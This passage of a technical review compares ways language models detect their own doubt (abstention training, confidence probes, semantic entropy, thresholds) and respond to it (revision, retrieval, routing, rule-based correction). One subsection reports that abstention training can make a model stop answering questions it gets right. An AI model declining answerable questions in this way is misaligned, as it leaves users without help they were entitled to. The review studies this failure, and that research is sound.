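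Each of these scores implicitly assigns a value to abstention. Accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, the hallucination rate counts it as a right one, and the difference between the two counts it as halfway between right and wrong. A model can lower its hallucination rate just by refusing questions at random.

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on a question-answering benchmark with retrieved documents. Training cut wrong answers from 43.5% of questions to 19.4%, and raised the gap between right and wrong answers from 5.3 to 37.2 percentage points. They attribute the improvement to the model better recognizing what it doesn't know. But right answers also rose, from 48.8% to 56.6%, which abstaining can't achieve, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from better recognition.

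The TruthRL paper also reports results for a version trained only to answer correctly, which answered almost everything and got 60.3% of all questions right. The TruthRL model answered 76% of questions, with a risk of 25.5%. If the accuracy-trained version had answered only 76%, its risk could have been anywhere from 21% with a perfect confidence score to 40% with a useless one. The main comparison doesn't apply a confidence threshold to that version, so it can't separate the benefit of learning to abstain from the benefit of learning to answer.

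### Better answers or better refusals

Zhang and colleagues split risk into two parts to separate these benefits. Let r₀ be the starting model's error rate when it answers everything. At coverage c, the risk after applying some method is

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

G_ans measures improvement in the answers as the number of wrong answers the method corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, divided by the number of questions answered. G_dis measures improvement in refusals as the share of declined questions that the starting model had answered wrongly.

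Suppose a model gets 500 out of 1,000 questions wrong, and a threshold withholds 400 answers, of which 340 are wrong. G_dis is 85%, and 160 errors remain among the 600 answers it gives, a risk of 26.7%. If training also corrects 40 of the remaining answers and makes 10 correct ones wrong, G_ans is 5% and the risk falls to 21.7%. An outside threshold doesn't change any answers, so its G_ans is zero.

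The comparison covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and three sets of short factual questions, which the models had to answer from memory. The researchers set each outside threshold to match TruthRL's coverage. They tried three confidence scores, including the average log-probability of the answer's tokens and P(True), the probability the model assigns to "True" when it is given its own answer.

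The third was semantic entropy, the spread of sampled answers across different meanings. Here the model answers each question ten more times with some randomness. Two answers go into the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "the city of Paris" count as one. If a share p_g of the answers falls into group g, the semantic entropy is

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \log p_g.$$

If all ten answers agree, the entropy H is 0. If seven mean Paris, two mean Lyon and one means Marseille, H is 0.80. If all ten differ, H is 2.30. Lower entropy counts as higher confidence.

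| Method | Abstained questions that the starting model got wrong (G_dis) | Gain from better answers (G_ans) |
|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 84.29% | 5.07% |
| Threshold on log-probability | 59.47% | 0 |
| Threshold on P(True) | 74.84% | 0 |
| Threshold on semantic entropy | 84.64% | 0 |

TruthRL looks much better at refusing than a threshold on log-probability, but no better than a threshold on semantic entropy. Its average risk was still 4.4 points lower than that of the semantic entropy threshold (26.9% against 31.3%), entirely because it was better at answering.

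Methods with equal averages can still differ at refusing in a particular setting, and a small difference has a large effect on risk when the model answers few questions, because the formula multiplies G_dis by (1 − c)/c. On one dataset, TruthRL made Qwen3-8B answer only 20% of questions, so each point of G_dis changed the risk by four points. Semantic entropy was about one point better at refusing there, and its risk was three points lower than TruthRL's, even though TruthRL had improved the answers.

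G_dis also has a weakness as a measure of self-knowledge, since it scores every refusal by what the starting model would have answered. If the model learns an answer in training but abstains anyway, the refusal still counts as a good one. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CalibraRL*, sampled more responses to questions on which Llama 3 8B had abstained. Its answers to many of these questions were mostly wrong, but it answered some correctly more than half the time and a few nearly always. TruthRL corrected more answers than it spoiled, so 84.29% probably overstates how well the trained model judges its current knowledge.

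### Train for accuracy, then apply a threshold

If abstention training helps mainly by improving answers, a developer could train the model only to answer well and use a confidence threshold for abstention. Zhang and colleagues call this method TAPS, short for "Train for Accuracy, then Post-hoc Select". During training, a right answer scores 1 and anything else, including abstaining, scores −1, so the model has no reason to abstain. Afterwards, the system shows only the answers whose confidence scores meet the threshold.

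Their best average score came from a probe, a small classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether an answer is right, as Alves and Vermeersch's does. It uses the last layer's activations at the end of the answer, and learns from the model's own answers to the training questions, labelled right or wrong. In use, the probe adds almost no computation, while semantic entropy requires generating ten more answers and comparing their meanings.

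The tests also covered two forms of abstention training besides TruthRL. R-Tuning teaches the model to follow each answer with "I am sure" or "I am unsure", and UCPO adjusts the value of an abstention during training. The table gives the average risk in percent at each method's own coverage. The TruthRL row averages three versions whose reward for abstaining is 0.5, 0 or −0.5.

| Abstention training | Its risk | Semantic entropy threshold, starting model | TAPS with a probe |
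|---|---|---|---|
| TruthRL | 27.45 | 31.22 | 25.96 |
| R-Tuning | 28.98 | 23.61 | 20.86 |
| UCPO | 31.96 | 24.63 | 22.55 |

TAPS beat R-Tuning by 8.1 points and UCPO by 9.4. Neither R-Tuning nor UCPO did as well as a threshold on the untrained model, so these results only weakly support putting the decision inside the model.

TAPS leads TruthRL by only 1.5 points and won 17 of 27 comparisons. It won all nine on Qwen3-8B, the one model built to reason at length before answering. On the other two models it won eight of 18, and its average risk was 0.3 points higher than TruthRL's. The 27 comparisons are also not fully independent, because the three versions of TruthRL behaved similarly and were compared with the same accuracy-trained models. There is good evidence that TAPS can match TruthRL, but whether it is better may depend on the model.

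The first stage has stronger support. With the same kind of confidence score and the same coverage, accuracy training lowered risk in 81 of 90 comparisons.

A second study favours making the decision outside the model, though its evidence is less clear. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, trained Qwen3-14B to abstain with four reinforcement learning recipes. They also trained a separate selector, a modified copy of the model that reads a question and a proposed answer and estimates whether the answer is right. On trivia questions, the model trained with one of the recipes answered 31.0% of the time, and 25.7% of those answers were wrong. The selector let through 30.9% of proposed answers, of which 14.5% were wrong. But the selector was trained on 2,000 questions and the recipes used 504, so the difference in error rates may not be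 due to where the decision is made. On a second dataset, 43% of the answers the selector let through were wrong, and it scored worse than a system that never answers.

### Can a trained model change how often it answers?

An operator can adjust a threshold outside the model to reach any coverage (the share of questions answered), whereas abstention training usually provides only one coverage level. Three versions of TruthRL were trained with different rewards for abstaining, yet their coverage differed by less than five percentage points in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. In the ninth, the version with the highest reward for abstaining answered the most questions, although that reward should have made it answer fewer.

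Zhang and colleagues then varied the reward for abstaining in finer steps on one model. At −1, the same reward as for a wrong answer, the model answered nearly everything. At −0.9, coverage dropped sharply, and raising the reward further changed it little. Dividing by the standard deviation, the step He and colleagues removed, would produce this pattern. At −1, abstentions and wrong answers receive the same reward, so training doesn't push the model toward either. At −0.9, in a group with only those two outcomes, the division makes a gap of 0.1 count as much as a gap of 1.

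#### When a model stops answering

Abstention training can also push a model to stop answering altogether. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) explains that if the model answers with probability p, the reward's pressure on this choice is proportional to p(1 − p). The factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.001. Training usually includes a second force that pulls the model back towards its original behaviour, but this shrinks by the same factor. Once the model has almost stopped answering, neither force can bring it back quickly.

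If answering loses points on average over the training set, a model can learn to decline easy questions as well as hard ones, because the same parameters handle both. One test used a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 500 questions that it usually answered correctly. Within ten training steps, its median probability of answering them fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less, although it was still right 94% to 97% of the time when forced to answer. When the reward signal from the hard questions was removed, the median stayed at 1.000.

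Because they had built the training set to make answering everything lose points, the result shows that a collapse can happen but not how often it does. A larger model also collapsed but recovered after more than 6,000 steps. TruthRL may avoid the problem because its penalty for a wrong answer is only 1, so answering is less likely to lose points on average. Che and colleagues propose training the model to answer every question and report its confidence, and applying a cut-off only in use, which moves the decision back outside the model.

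#### Adjustable models

RLEC, which trains one model to follow a target in the prompt, shows that a decision inside the model doesn't have to be fixed. A second method reaches the same result by another route. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, replace the average reward with

$$(1-c)\,\log P(\text{right}) + c\,\log\bigl(1 - P(\text{wrong})\bigr),$$

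where c sets the level of caution. The first logarithm falls without limit as the chance of a right answer approaches zero, so training keeps pushing a silent model to answer. They trained one model with five prompts, from "always attempt an answer" to "avoid guessing". On competition mathematics, the most cautious prompt cut wrong answers from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. By these figures, at least a third of the answers it still gave were wrong.

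Neither the RLEC paper nor the TAPS paper tests the other's method. The closest evidence comes from RLCR, which combines a confidence report with an outside cut-off. RLEC roughly matched it at equal coverage. According to He and colleagues, RLCR's reported confidence only took values in steps of 0.1, so few cut-offs were available. A probe would not have this problem because its score is continuous.

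The method Arora and colleagues tested clearly outperformed RLCR on mathematics, giving more right answers at the same rate of wrong ones. But the two methods also train the model to answer differently, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from better answers and how much from better choices about when to refuse. TruthRL's lead over a confidence threshold looked similar until Zhang and colleagues split it into parts.

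The other test is better evidence for deciding inside the model. In the game Minesweeper, a model uncovers squares one at a time and loses if it hits a mine. Each move changes what the model knows and which moves are safe, so it can't simply score a finished answer. Training with c = 0.5 raised the share of games won from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the share lost from 17.0% to 6.0%. An outside monitor could score each move, but it couldn't teach the model to play towards safer positions.

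#### Changes in wording and data

A model's trained decision about whether to answer can depend on the wording of the prompt. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) trained OLMo 3 7B on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9. The model answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at 0.3, a more lenient threshold that it had not seen in training. At 0.75 it answered 1%, and adding the line "Keep your reply to a few words" raised that rate to at least 93%. The same training worked better on Qwen2.5, and RLEC trained on many more thresholds, so these results may not hold for other models or training methods.

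The first of these mistakes can't happen with an outside threshold, because raising the threshold never lets more answers through. But the confidence scores can still be wrong about how reliable the answers are. Moon used one trivia dataset to convert P(True) into a probability, then applied the same conversion to another dataset. With a threshold of 0.75, the system answered 29% of the questions and scored worse than one that always abstains. Moon also cites a 2025 study by Mohamadi and colleagues in which models trained separately for each penalty beat an outside threshold when the penalties were high.

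### Access and independence

The argument over whether the decision belongs inside the model combines two separate choices: what information the confidence estimate uses, and what turns that estimate into a decision. A probe, for example, estimates confidence from the model's internal activations, but the decision happens outside the model.

| System | Information used | What decides | How to change coverage |
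|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability threshold | Probabilities of the answer's tokens | A cut-off | Move the cut-off |
| Semantic entropy threshold | Ten more answers | A cut-off | Move the cut-off |
| TAPS with a probe | Internal activations | A cut-off | Move the cut-off |
| TruthRL | Anything the model computes | The model | Retrain, with little effect |
| RLEC | Anything the model computes | The model | Change the target in the prompt |

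Supporters of making the decision inside the model want it to draw on everything the model computes. A probe already provides much of that access. On the starting models, the probe did no better than semantic entropy. At TruthRL's coverage, its average risk was 31.4%, compared with 31.2% for semantic entropy. After accuracy training, the probe had the lower risk, at 26.0% compared with 27.3%.

The probe probably moved ahead because accuracy training can weaken the model's own confidence signals. In the TAPS experiments, this training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points in every setting. But on Llama, log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often became much worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The probe, which the researchers had retrained on the activations of the newly trained model, held up better.

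Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that reinforcement learning keeps moving probability towards whatever earns more reward, even if it is only slightly better than the alternatives, so the model ends up nearly certain of answers that are only likely. They largely reversed this in Qwen3-4B by training it further on labelled examples, including correct solutions it had written itself. The average AUROC for its confidence rose from 0.806 to 0.879, and its calibration error fell from 0.163 to 0.034. The extra training covered the same seven tasks as the tests, so the gain may be smaller on new tasks.

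Any later training that changes a model's answers can also change a monitor inside the model. The monitor is harder to correct than a probe, which a developer can retrain alone using a new set of labelled answers.

None of the systems in the table is independent of the model, wherever the cut-off is applied. If a model has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it may give that date a high probability, repeat it in all ten samples and rate it "True". A model trained to decide whether to answer would base that decision on the same error. A probe would catch the mistake only if the activations behind it differed from those behind a correct date. Terven and colleagues' selector was trained separately, but it started as a copy of the model and may have the same gaps.

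Suppose a monitor inside the model misses 20 of 100 errors and a second checker misses 30. If their misses are unrelated, only about six errors get past both. If the second checker also misses all 20 that the first one missed, it catches no additional errors. A less accurate checker based on another model or on retrieved documents could therefore be a more useful addition than a better probe.

Some evidence suggests that trained models make little use of their special access. Moon found that the trained OLMo model chose questions no better than a rule based on how often other models answered each question correctly. The model seems to have learned which questions are hard in general, which an outside system could also learn. On Qwen2.5, training on the model's own record worked slightly better than training on another model's, but that result comes from a single run.

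### An experiment that would decide

Abstention training changes both how well a model answers and how it refuses, so a fair test has to hold the answers fixed. RLEC makes this possible because a target of zero is an instruction to answer everything.

Researchers could train two copies of one model on the same questions with the same amount of computation. Copy A would earn reward only for right answers, as in TAPS, and copy B would learn to follow targets with RLEC. They would then make two comparisons at matched coverage:

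- **B's own decisions against a probe on B.** Give B a target of 0.8 and record which questions it answers. Then give it a target of zero, train a probe on its activations, and let the probe accept the same number of answers. The model is the same in both cases, so a difference in risk would come mainly from the decision. Its answers may change with the target, so the researchers should also compare the two on the questions where the answer stayed the same.
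- **A probe on A against a probe on B.** This would show whether learning to abstain makes the model better or worse at answering.

With 10,000 questions, a coverage of 50% and a risk of 25%, each measured risk would have a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points from chance. Differences between training runs may matter more. In Terven and colleagues' study, one recipe clearly beat another in the first run but lost to it in the third, so the experiment would need several training runs of each copy.

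The researchers should fix every probe and cut-off in advance, then repeat both comparisons on unfamiliar topics, on obscure facts (where RLEC barely helped) and with harmless changes to the prompt. If B's own decisions have a lower risk than those of the probe on B in most runs, including on the new questions, the decision belongs inside the model. If the risks are equal, the probe is the better choice, because an operator can test it, retrain it and move its cut-off without changing the model.

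## What should the model do once it detects doubt?

The system must respond to a doubtful answer, whether the model itself or an outside cut-off flags it. Abstaining is the simplest response, but it carries a penalty under Chow's rule and discards answers that the system could have repaired. The table lists the main options.

| Action | Trigger it suits | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | Any doubt, if mistakes are expensive | The user gets no answer |
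| Ask for clarification | A question with several meanings | The user's time |
| Pass the case to a person | Unfamiliar or high-stakes inputs | Staff time and delay |
| Pass the case to a stronger model | Questions too hard for the first model | A fee and some delay for each call |
| Retrieve information | A missing or outdated fact | Search time and more text to process |
| Reason further | A slip in a long calculation | More computation |
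| Replace the prediction | Errors that follow a known pattern | Labelled cases to learn the pattern from |

The wrong action can be useless even when the doubt is justified. If the answer to a question could be either "anagram" or "dyslexia", a clarifying question can establish which one the user means, while a search would find pages about both. If someone asks for the date of an obscure treaty, a search may help but a clarifying question won't.

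### When changing an answer helps

The last four actions can all replace the model's first answer with a different one, which may be worse. Suppose a share w of the flagged answers is wrong. The intervention fixes a fraction f of the wrong answers and breaks a fraction b of the right ones. The net gain in right answers, per flagged answer, is

$$G = wf - (1-w)\,b.$$

Take f = 0.3 and b = 0.1. If 40 of 100 flagged answers are wrong, the intervention fixes 12 and breaks 6, so G is +0.06. If only 20 are wrong, it fixes 6 and breaks 8, so G is −0.02. The gain is positive when

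$$w > \frac{b}{f+b},$$

which is 25% here. A better detector helps by raising w, and a better intervention helps by raising f or lowering b.

A positive gain means only that changing the answers is better than keeping them. At w = 0.4, the intervention lowers the error rate on flagged answers from 40% to 34%. If the loss is 0.2 for an abstention and 1 for an error, the system should still abstain on all the flagged answers.

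In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) gives the formula for a model that reconsiders every answer, in which case w is its overall error rate. Zhang asked 29 open-weight language models to revise their answers without new information. Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about passages), 10 of 28 on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

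Two of the results show how much depends on w. Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K and Llama-3.1-70B on BoolQ each fixed 35% of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke 19% of its right answers and the larger one only 5%. Yet the smaller model gained 25.5 percentage points and the larger one lost 1.1, because 83% of the smaller model's first answers were wrong, compared with 11% of the larger model's. By the formula, the larger model needed an error rate above about 13% to benefit. (Llama-3.1-8B normally does far better on GSM8K, so some of its gain may come from the way the test collected its first answers.)

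The values of f and b also depend on the model and the prompt. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, a 2026 paper, reports that weaker models corrected their own errors 1.6 to 1.7 times as often as a stronger one, and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors. Zhang compared five ways of asking 11 models to reconsider their BoolQ answers. All five lowered average accuracy, and a neutral request lowered it least. More forceful instructions to switch answers caused more errors than they corrected.

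#### Revising only some answers

Zhang also trained classifiers to decide, from the first answer alone, whether to ask for a revision. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer cut accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising selectively raised it to 86.0%. But selection can also lose the gains from revision. On causal inference, revising every answer raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, while using the classifier left it at 56.1%. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records are not enough to confirm that every classifier was tested on fresh data.

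A confidence score estimates only w, the chance that an answer is wrong, which may be why selection is difficult. Two answers can be equally likely to be wrong when only one is fixable. A model that has made an arithmetic mistake may find it on a second reading, but rereading won't supply a date it never learned.

#### Revising repeatedly

More rounds of revision don't remove the problem. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) models the chance that a question has a right answer after each round. If f and b stay the same from round to round, this chance approaches

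$$\frac{f}{f+b}.$$

With f = 0.3 and b = 0.1, the limit is 75%. A 60% chance of a right answer rises to 66% after one round and 69.6% after two, while an 80% chance falls to 78% and then 76.8%. At the limit, the error rate is 25%, the break-even value of w, so each new round fixes as many answers as it breaks.

*Refining Over Resampling* (2026) points out that when a system takes a vote among several answers, revision can break more of them than it fixes without lowering final accuracy. Suppose a model answers two questions five times each. On the first question, all five answers are right, and revision breaks two of them. On the second, only two are right, and revision fixes one more. The number of right answers falls from seven to six, but the majority is now right on both questions instead of only the first.

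### Rules that detect and correct errors

If a classifier's mistakes follow a pattern, a system can learn the pattern and replace the prediction without running the model again. *Probabilistic Foundations for Metacognition via Hybrid-AI* (Shakarian, Simari and Bastian, 2025) reviews one such method, called error detecting and correcting rules. In the paper's example, a model labels pictures of cars with a make and a country. If the model predicts both "Toyota" and "US", a detecting rule marks "Toyota" as wrong and a correcting rule changes it to "Dodge".

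Xi, Scaria and colleagues (2023), in *Rule-Based Error Detection and Correction to Operationalize Movement Trajectory Classification*, used such rules on models that infer from GPS data whether someone is walking, cycling, driving or taking a bus or train. An engineer first lists conditions that might signal an error, such as an unusually high speed or a disagreement with a second classifier. For each class, the algorithm then works as follows:

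1. Discard any condition that would flag too many right predictions.
2. From the rest, add the condition that catches the most errors together with those already chosen.
3. Repeat until no further condition fits within the limit.

The limit is on recall, the share of a class's true members that the model labels correctly. If the data contain 500 bus journeys and recall may fall by at most 0.02, the rules for "bus" can flag no more than 10 correctly labelled bus journeys. A second algorithm builds the correcting rules by pairing each chosen condition with the class the model predicted and finding combinations for which another label is usually right.

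#### When the rules help

Shakarian and colleagues prove when a detecting rule raises precision, the share of a class's predictions that are right. If the class has precision P and the rule flags a fraction s of its predictions, of which a share w is wrong, removing the flagged predictions changes precision by

$$\frac{s}{1-s}\,\bigl(w-(1-P)\bigr).$$

Precision therefore rises exactly when the flagged predictions are wrong more often than the class's predictions as a whole. Suppose the model predicts "Toyota" 100 times and is right 80 times. A rule flags 20 of these predictions, and 12 of the 20 are wrong. The formula gives a rise of 0.25 × (0.6 − 0.2), or 10 percentage points, which takes precision from 80% to 90% (72 of the remaining 80 predictions are right). Recall cannot rise, since the rule removes predictions and adds none. If there were 100 Toyotas in all, recall drops from 80% to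 72%.

Replacing the label is much harder. Suppose the 20 flagged cars are 8 Toyotas, 5 Dodges and 7 cars of other makes. Relabelling them all "Dodge" reduces the number of right answers from 8 to 5. In the net-gain formula, w is 0.6 and f is 5/12, but b is 1, because giving every flagged car the same new label breaks every right answer. The gain is −0.15 per flagged car. Relabelling lowered accuracy even though the detector worked well, flagging a group in which the model was wrong three times as often as usual.

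Shakarian and colleagues explain why this may happen often. If a model can't tell the cars in some group apart, good training makes it choose the most common label in the group. That label may be wrong most of the time and still be wrong less often than any other. A rule can improve on this choice only if it has information that separates the cars, such as the output of a different model. Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite this result as a basic limit on systems that monitor themselves.

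The formal theorem states that relabelling can't raise the precision of "Dodge" if the share of Dodges among the relabelled cars is no higher than that precision was before. Overall accuracy can still rise. If the 20 flagged cars were 9 Dodges, 6 Toyotas and 5 others, relabelling them would add a net three right answers but lower a "Dodge" precision of 70%.

#### Detection and correction in practice

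Xi and colleagues' results show a similar gap between detecting errors and correcting them. They measured detection with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines the share of flagged predictions that were wrong with the share of wrong predictions that were flagged.

| Model | F1 for detecting errors | Accuracy without rules | Accuracy with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCNa | 0.969 | 75.1% | 76.3% |
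| LRCN | 0.875 | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| CNN | 0.984 | 75.5% | 75.5% |

The rules detected errors best on the CNN, where correction gained nothing. They found 98% of the CNN's errors with almost no false alarms. If those figures hold on the same test data, abstaining on the flagged journeys instead would have cut the error rate from about 25% to under 1%, and the model would still have answered about three-quarters of the time.

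Correction helped more when the rules contained information that the models lacked. Xi and colleagues trained the models without walking or driving journeys, then gave the rule learner 20% of the examples from those two classes. Correction then raised accuracy by 17% to 18%, to about 0.65, without retraining the models.

Detection rules reduce recall, and a later system compensates by combining several models. In *Consistency-based Abductive Reasoning over Perceptual Errors of Multiple Pre-trained Models*, Leiva, Ngu and colleagues (2025) learn separate rules for each model, then search for the largest set of unflagged predictions that keeps contradictions below a limit. If one model's "truck" label is doubtful, another model's label for the same object can replace it. On 15 sets of simulated aerial images, the system's accuracy was on average 16.6% higher, in relative terms, than the best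 single model's.

### Reasoning further

A language model can also try to repair an answer while still working on it. *Reflective Confidence* (Zeng, Yang and Wang, 2025) builds on DeepConf, which has a model attempt a problem many times, stops any attempt whose confidence drops too low, and takes a vote among the rest. The new system lets the model try to correct the doubtful attempts instead of stopping them.

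The confidence score measures how strongly the model's probabilities favour one next token over other likely ones, averaged over a window of recent tokens. (The paper's formula averages the log-probabilities of the likeliest tokens, so it needs a minus sign for higher values to mean more confidence.) To set the cut-off, the system generates 16 warm-up solutions, records the lowest confidence in each, and takes the 10th percentile of those values. When the confidence of a later attempt drops below the cut-off, the system pauses the attempt and gives the model the problem, the partial solution and an instruction to look for errors. It then adds the correction to the partial solution, and the model continues from there.

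Zeng and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition. The table shows results with 32 attempts per problem, including the warm-up.

| Response to low confidence | Accuracy | Interrupted attempts that ended right | Tokens (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain voting) | 70.0% | – | 16.7 |
| Stop the attempt (DeepConf) | 73.3% | – | 15.6 |
| Restart from the last sentence | 76.7% | 35.4% | 16.5 |
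| Look for errors and continue | 83.3% | 65.8% | 18.0 |

Reflection used 15% more tokens than DeepConf and solved three more of the 30 problems. A three-problem difference on one test with one model is weak evidence by itself, although reflection had the same lead with only two attempts per problem.

Of the interrupted attempts, 65.8% ended right, but the net gain from reflection depends on how many would have succeeded anyway. Reflection gained about 16 points if half of the interrupted attempts would have succeeded without it, but lost about 4 if 70% would have. The paper doesn't report how many would have, but restarting from the last sentence is close to letting the model carry on, and only 35.4% of the restarted attempts ended right, which suggests a large gain.

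*Meta-R1* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses a cruder trigger. It counts words such as "wait" and "alternatively" in each stretch of reasoning. When their frequency passes a fixed threshold, a second model checks the passage and inserts advice if it finds an error. On three mathematics tests, a 14-billion-parameter model's average accuracy rose from 84.0% to 85.7%, and it used about a third fewer tokens. The system also plans each problem in advance and limits the length of the reasoning, so the trigger may account for little of the improvement.

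### Retrieving information

A system that searches for information has to monitor the search as well as the answer. In *Deep Search with Hierarchical Meta-Cognitive Monitoring*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that uncertainty in an agent's reasoning means little until it is compared with the documents the agent has found. If five documents give conflicting dates, the agent should be uncertain. If all five agree and the agent is still uncertain, something has probably gone wrong. Confident reasoning from conflicting documents is also suspicious.

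Their monitor groups the documents by meaning and calculates the entropy of the groups. It uses steps from past successful searches to fit a straight line relating this entropy to the entropy of the agent's reasoning, and flags any step more than two standard deviations from the line. A second model then looks up two similar steps from past successes and two from past failures, and suggests what the agent should do next.

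This selective monitor raised the average accuracy of Tongyi-DeepResearch, an open-source agent, from 57.0% to 63.2% on four tests. A critic that checked every step raised it only to 58.6%. Across two agents, the critic added 12% to 22% to the running time, while the monitor added 3% to 7%.

On one test, the agent alone scored 51% and the full system scored 62%. When the researchers removed the comparison with the documents, accuracy fell to 57%, and when they removed the record of past successes and failures, it fell to 53%. The record, which helps choose the response, therefore contributed more than the document comparison, which helps decide when to respond. The test had only 100 questions, but removing the record also hurt the two other agents slightly more than removing the comparison did.

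### Passing the question to a stronger model

Passing a question to a larger model costs money and takes time. The net-gain formula still applies, with f as the share of the smaller model's errors that the larger model corrects and b as the share of the smaller model's right answers that the larger model gets wrong.

#### Confidence tokens

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, train a small model to label its own answers as confident or unconfident. In their method, Self-REF, the model first answers a set of training questions, and a "confident" token is added after each right answer and an "unconfident" token after each wrong one. The model then trains on these examples, but the wrong answers are excluded from the learning signal so that it doesn't learn to repeat them. When the trained model answers a new question, its confidence score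 is the probability of the "confident" token divided by the combined probability of both tokens. The system sends the question to a larger model if the score is below a threshold.

The table shows the share of questions Llama 3 8B had to pass to Llama 3 70B for the pair to match the larger model's accuracy. The last column uses the probabilities that a fine-tuned model assigned to its answers.

| Test | Confidence tokens | Answer probabilities |
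|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 39% | 90% |
| OpenbookQA (elementary science) | 49% | 70% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 65% | 70% |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 40% | 80% |

On MMLU, the system was about twice as fast as using the larger model for every question. Some of the benefit comes from extra training, since Chuang and colleagues trained the small model on each task but not the large one. The result also depends on matching the training to the task. When Llama 3 8B was trained on OpenbookQA instead of MMLU, it had to pass about 70% of MMLU questions to the larger model, up from 39%.

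#### Deciding before answering

Self-REF generates an answer with the small model even when it then discards that answer. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026), Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues instead train a model to decide, before it attempts an answer, whether to solve a question or delegate it. They let the original model try each training question five times. They label a mathematics question solvable if at least one attempt is right, and a multiple-choice science question solvable if at least three are. They then use reinforcement learning to reward the model for predicting the label.

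Training a model to judge its ability can change that ability, so the researchers retested each model's problem-solving after training. Models given supervised training on the bare labels kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while those trained with reinforcement learning kept all of it.

They then paired two small local models with a much larger cloud model on mathematics questions.

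| Method | Accuracy with Qwen3-1.7B | Accuracy with Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 60% | 69% |
| Random choice, same number of cloud calls | 65% | 72% |
| Trained self-assessment | 73% | 80% |
| Cloud model only | 86% | 86% |

The decision took at most about half a second per question. Self-assessment clearly beat random choice, but it wasn't compared with a confidence threshold that made the same number of cloud calls. A separate test of which questions Qwen3-4B could solve gives some indication. The trained model scored 0.80 on a measure that averages F1 over the two decisions, compared with 0.78 for checking agreement among five sampled answers. Much of its advantage is therefore that it uses less computation, since it needs no sampled answers.

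The definition of "solvable" is also poorly suited to this use. A model with a 30% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in five attempts, so training would usually teach it to keep a problem that it gets wrong 70% of the time.

Yang and colleagues found that the decisions reflect each model's own abilities. On 722 programming problems, the decisions tracked the model's own success rate much more closely than an unrelated model's.

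### Updating the model on new inputs

In test-time adaptation, a more drastic response, the model changes its own parameters as unlabelled inputs arrive. The best-known method, TENT (2021), works on networks with batch normalisation layers, which subtract an average from their values, divide by a measure of spread, and then apply a learned scale and shift. Averages from clear training photographs may not suit foggy ones. TENT recalculates the average and spread from each new batch of images, then adjusts the scales and shifts to lower the entropy of the network's predictions, as Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026) explain in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*.

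On CIFAR-10 photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity, TENT raised average accuracy by 13.3 percentage points, from 73.5%. Recalculating the averages and spreads alone gained 12.2 points, so lowering the entropy contributed only about one point. TENT and the two other methods in the study each did worse than the unchanged network in 6 or 7 of the 75 conditions. These were mostly mild changes in brightness, fog, contrast or focus, where the network was already at least 90% accurate, so, as with revised answers, adaptation could correct few errors but could make many right answers wrong.

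Lowering entropy is a risky goal because a network can become more certain without becoming more accurate. If its two raw outputs are 2 and 1, its confidence is 0.73. Doubling both raises the confidence to 0.88 and leaves the answer unchanged. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes this shortcut and another, in which the network favours one class for every input. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) reports that networks often end up predicting a single class for every image. Guha Majumdar and Saha saw no such collapse over 256 batches, so the danger depends on the setting.

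Final entropy is also a poor indicator of whether adaptation worked. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) reports two runs of a related method that differed only in their random seed. They reached almost the same entropy, 0.247 and 0.241, but their accuracies were 45.1% and 34.6%. *Entropy Minimization without Model Collapse* (2026), which studies medical images, concludes that why entropy minimization succeeds or fails remains poorly understood.

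Adaptation can also disable the monitor, because it raises confidence whether or not the answers improve. A cut-off chosen beforehand may then start to accept errors that it used to reject. A bad update also affects every later input until someone resets the model, whereas a bad revision spoils only one answer.

### Separating the trigger from the response

Nearly all of these results are compatible with a static threshold. A low score can trigger a search, a second attempt or a call to a larger model as easily as an abstention. Self-REF passes a question on when its score falls below a threshold, Reflective Confidence interrupts an attempt at a preset percentile, and the search monitor uses a limit of two standard deviations. The success of an adaptive response is therefore not evidence that detection must also be adaptive.

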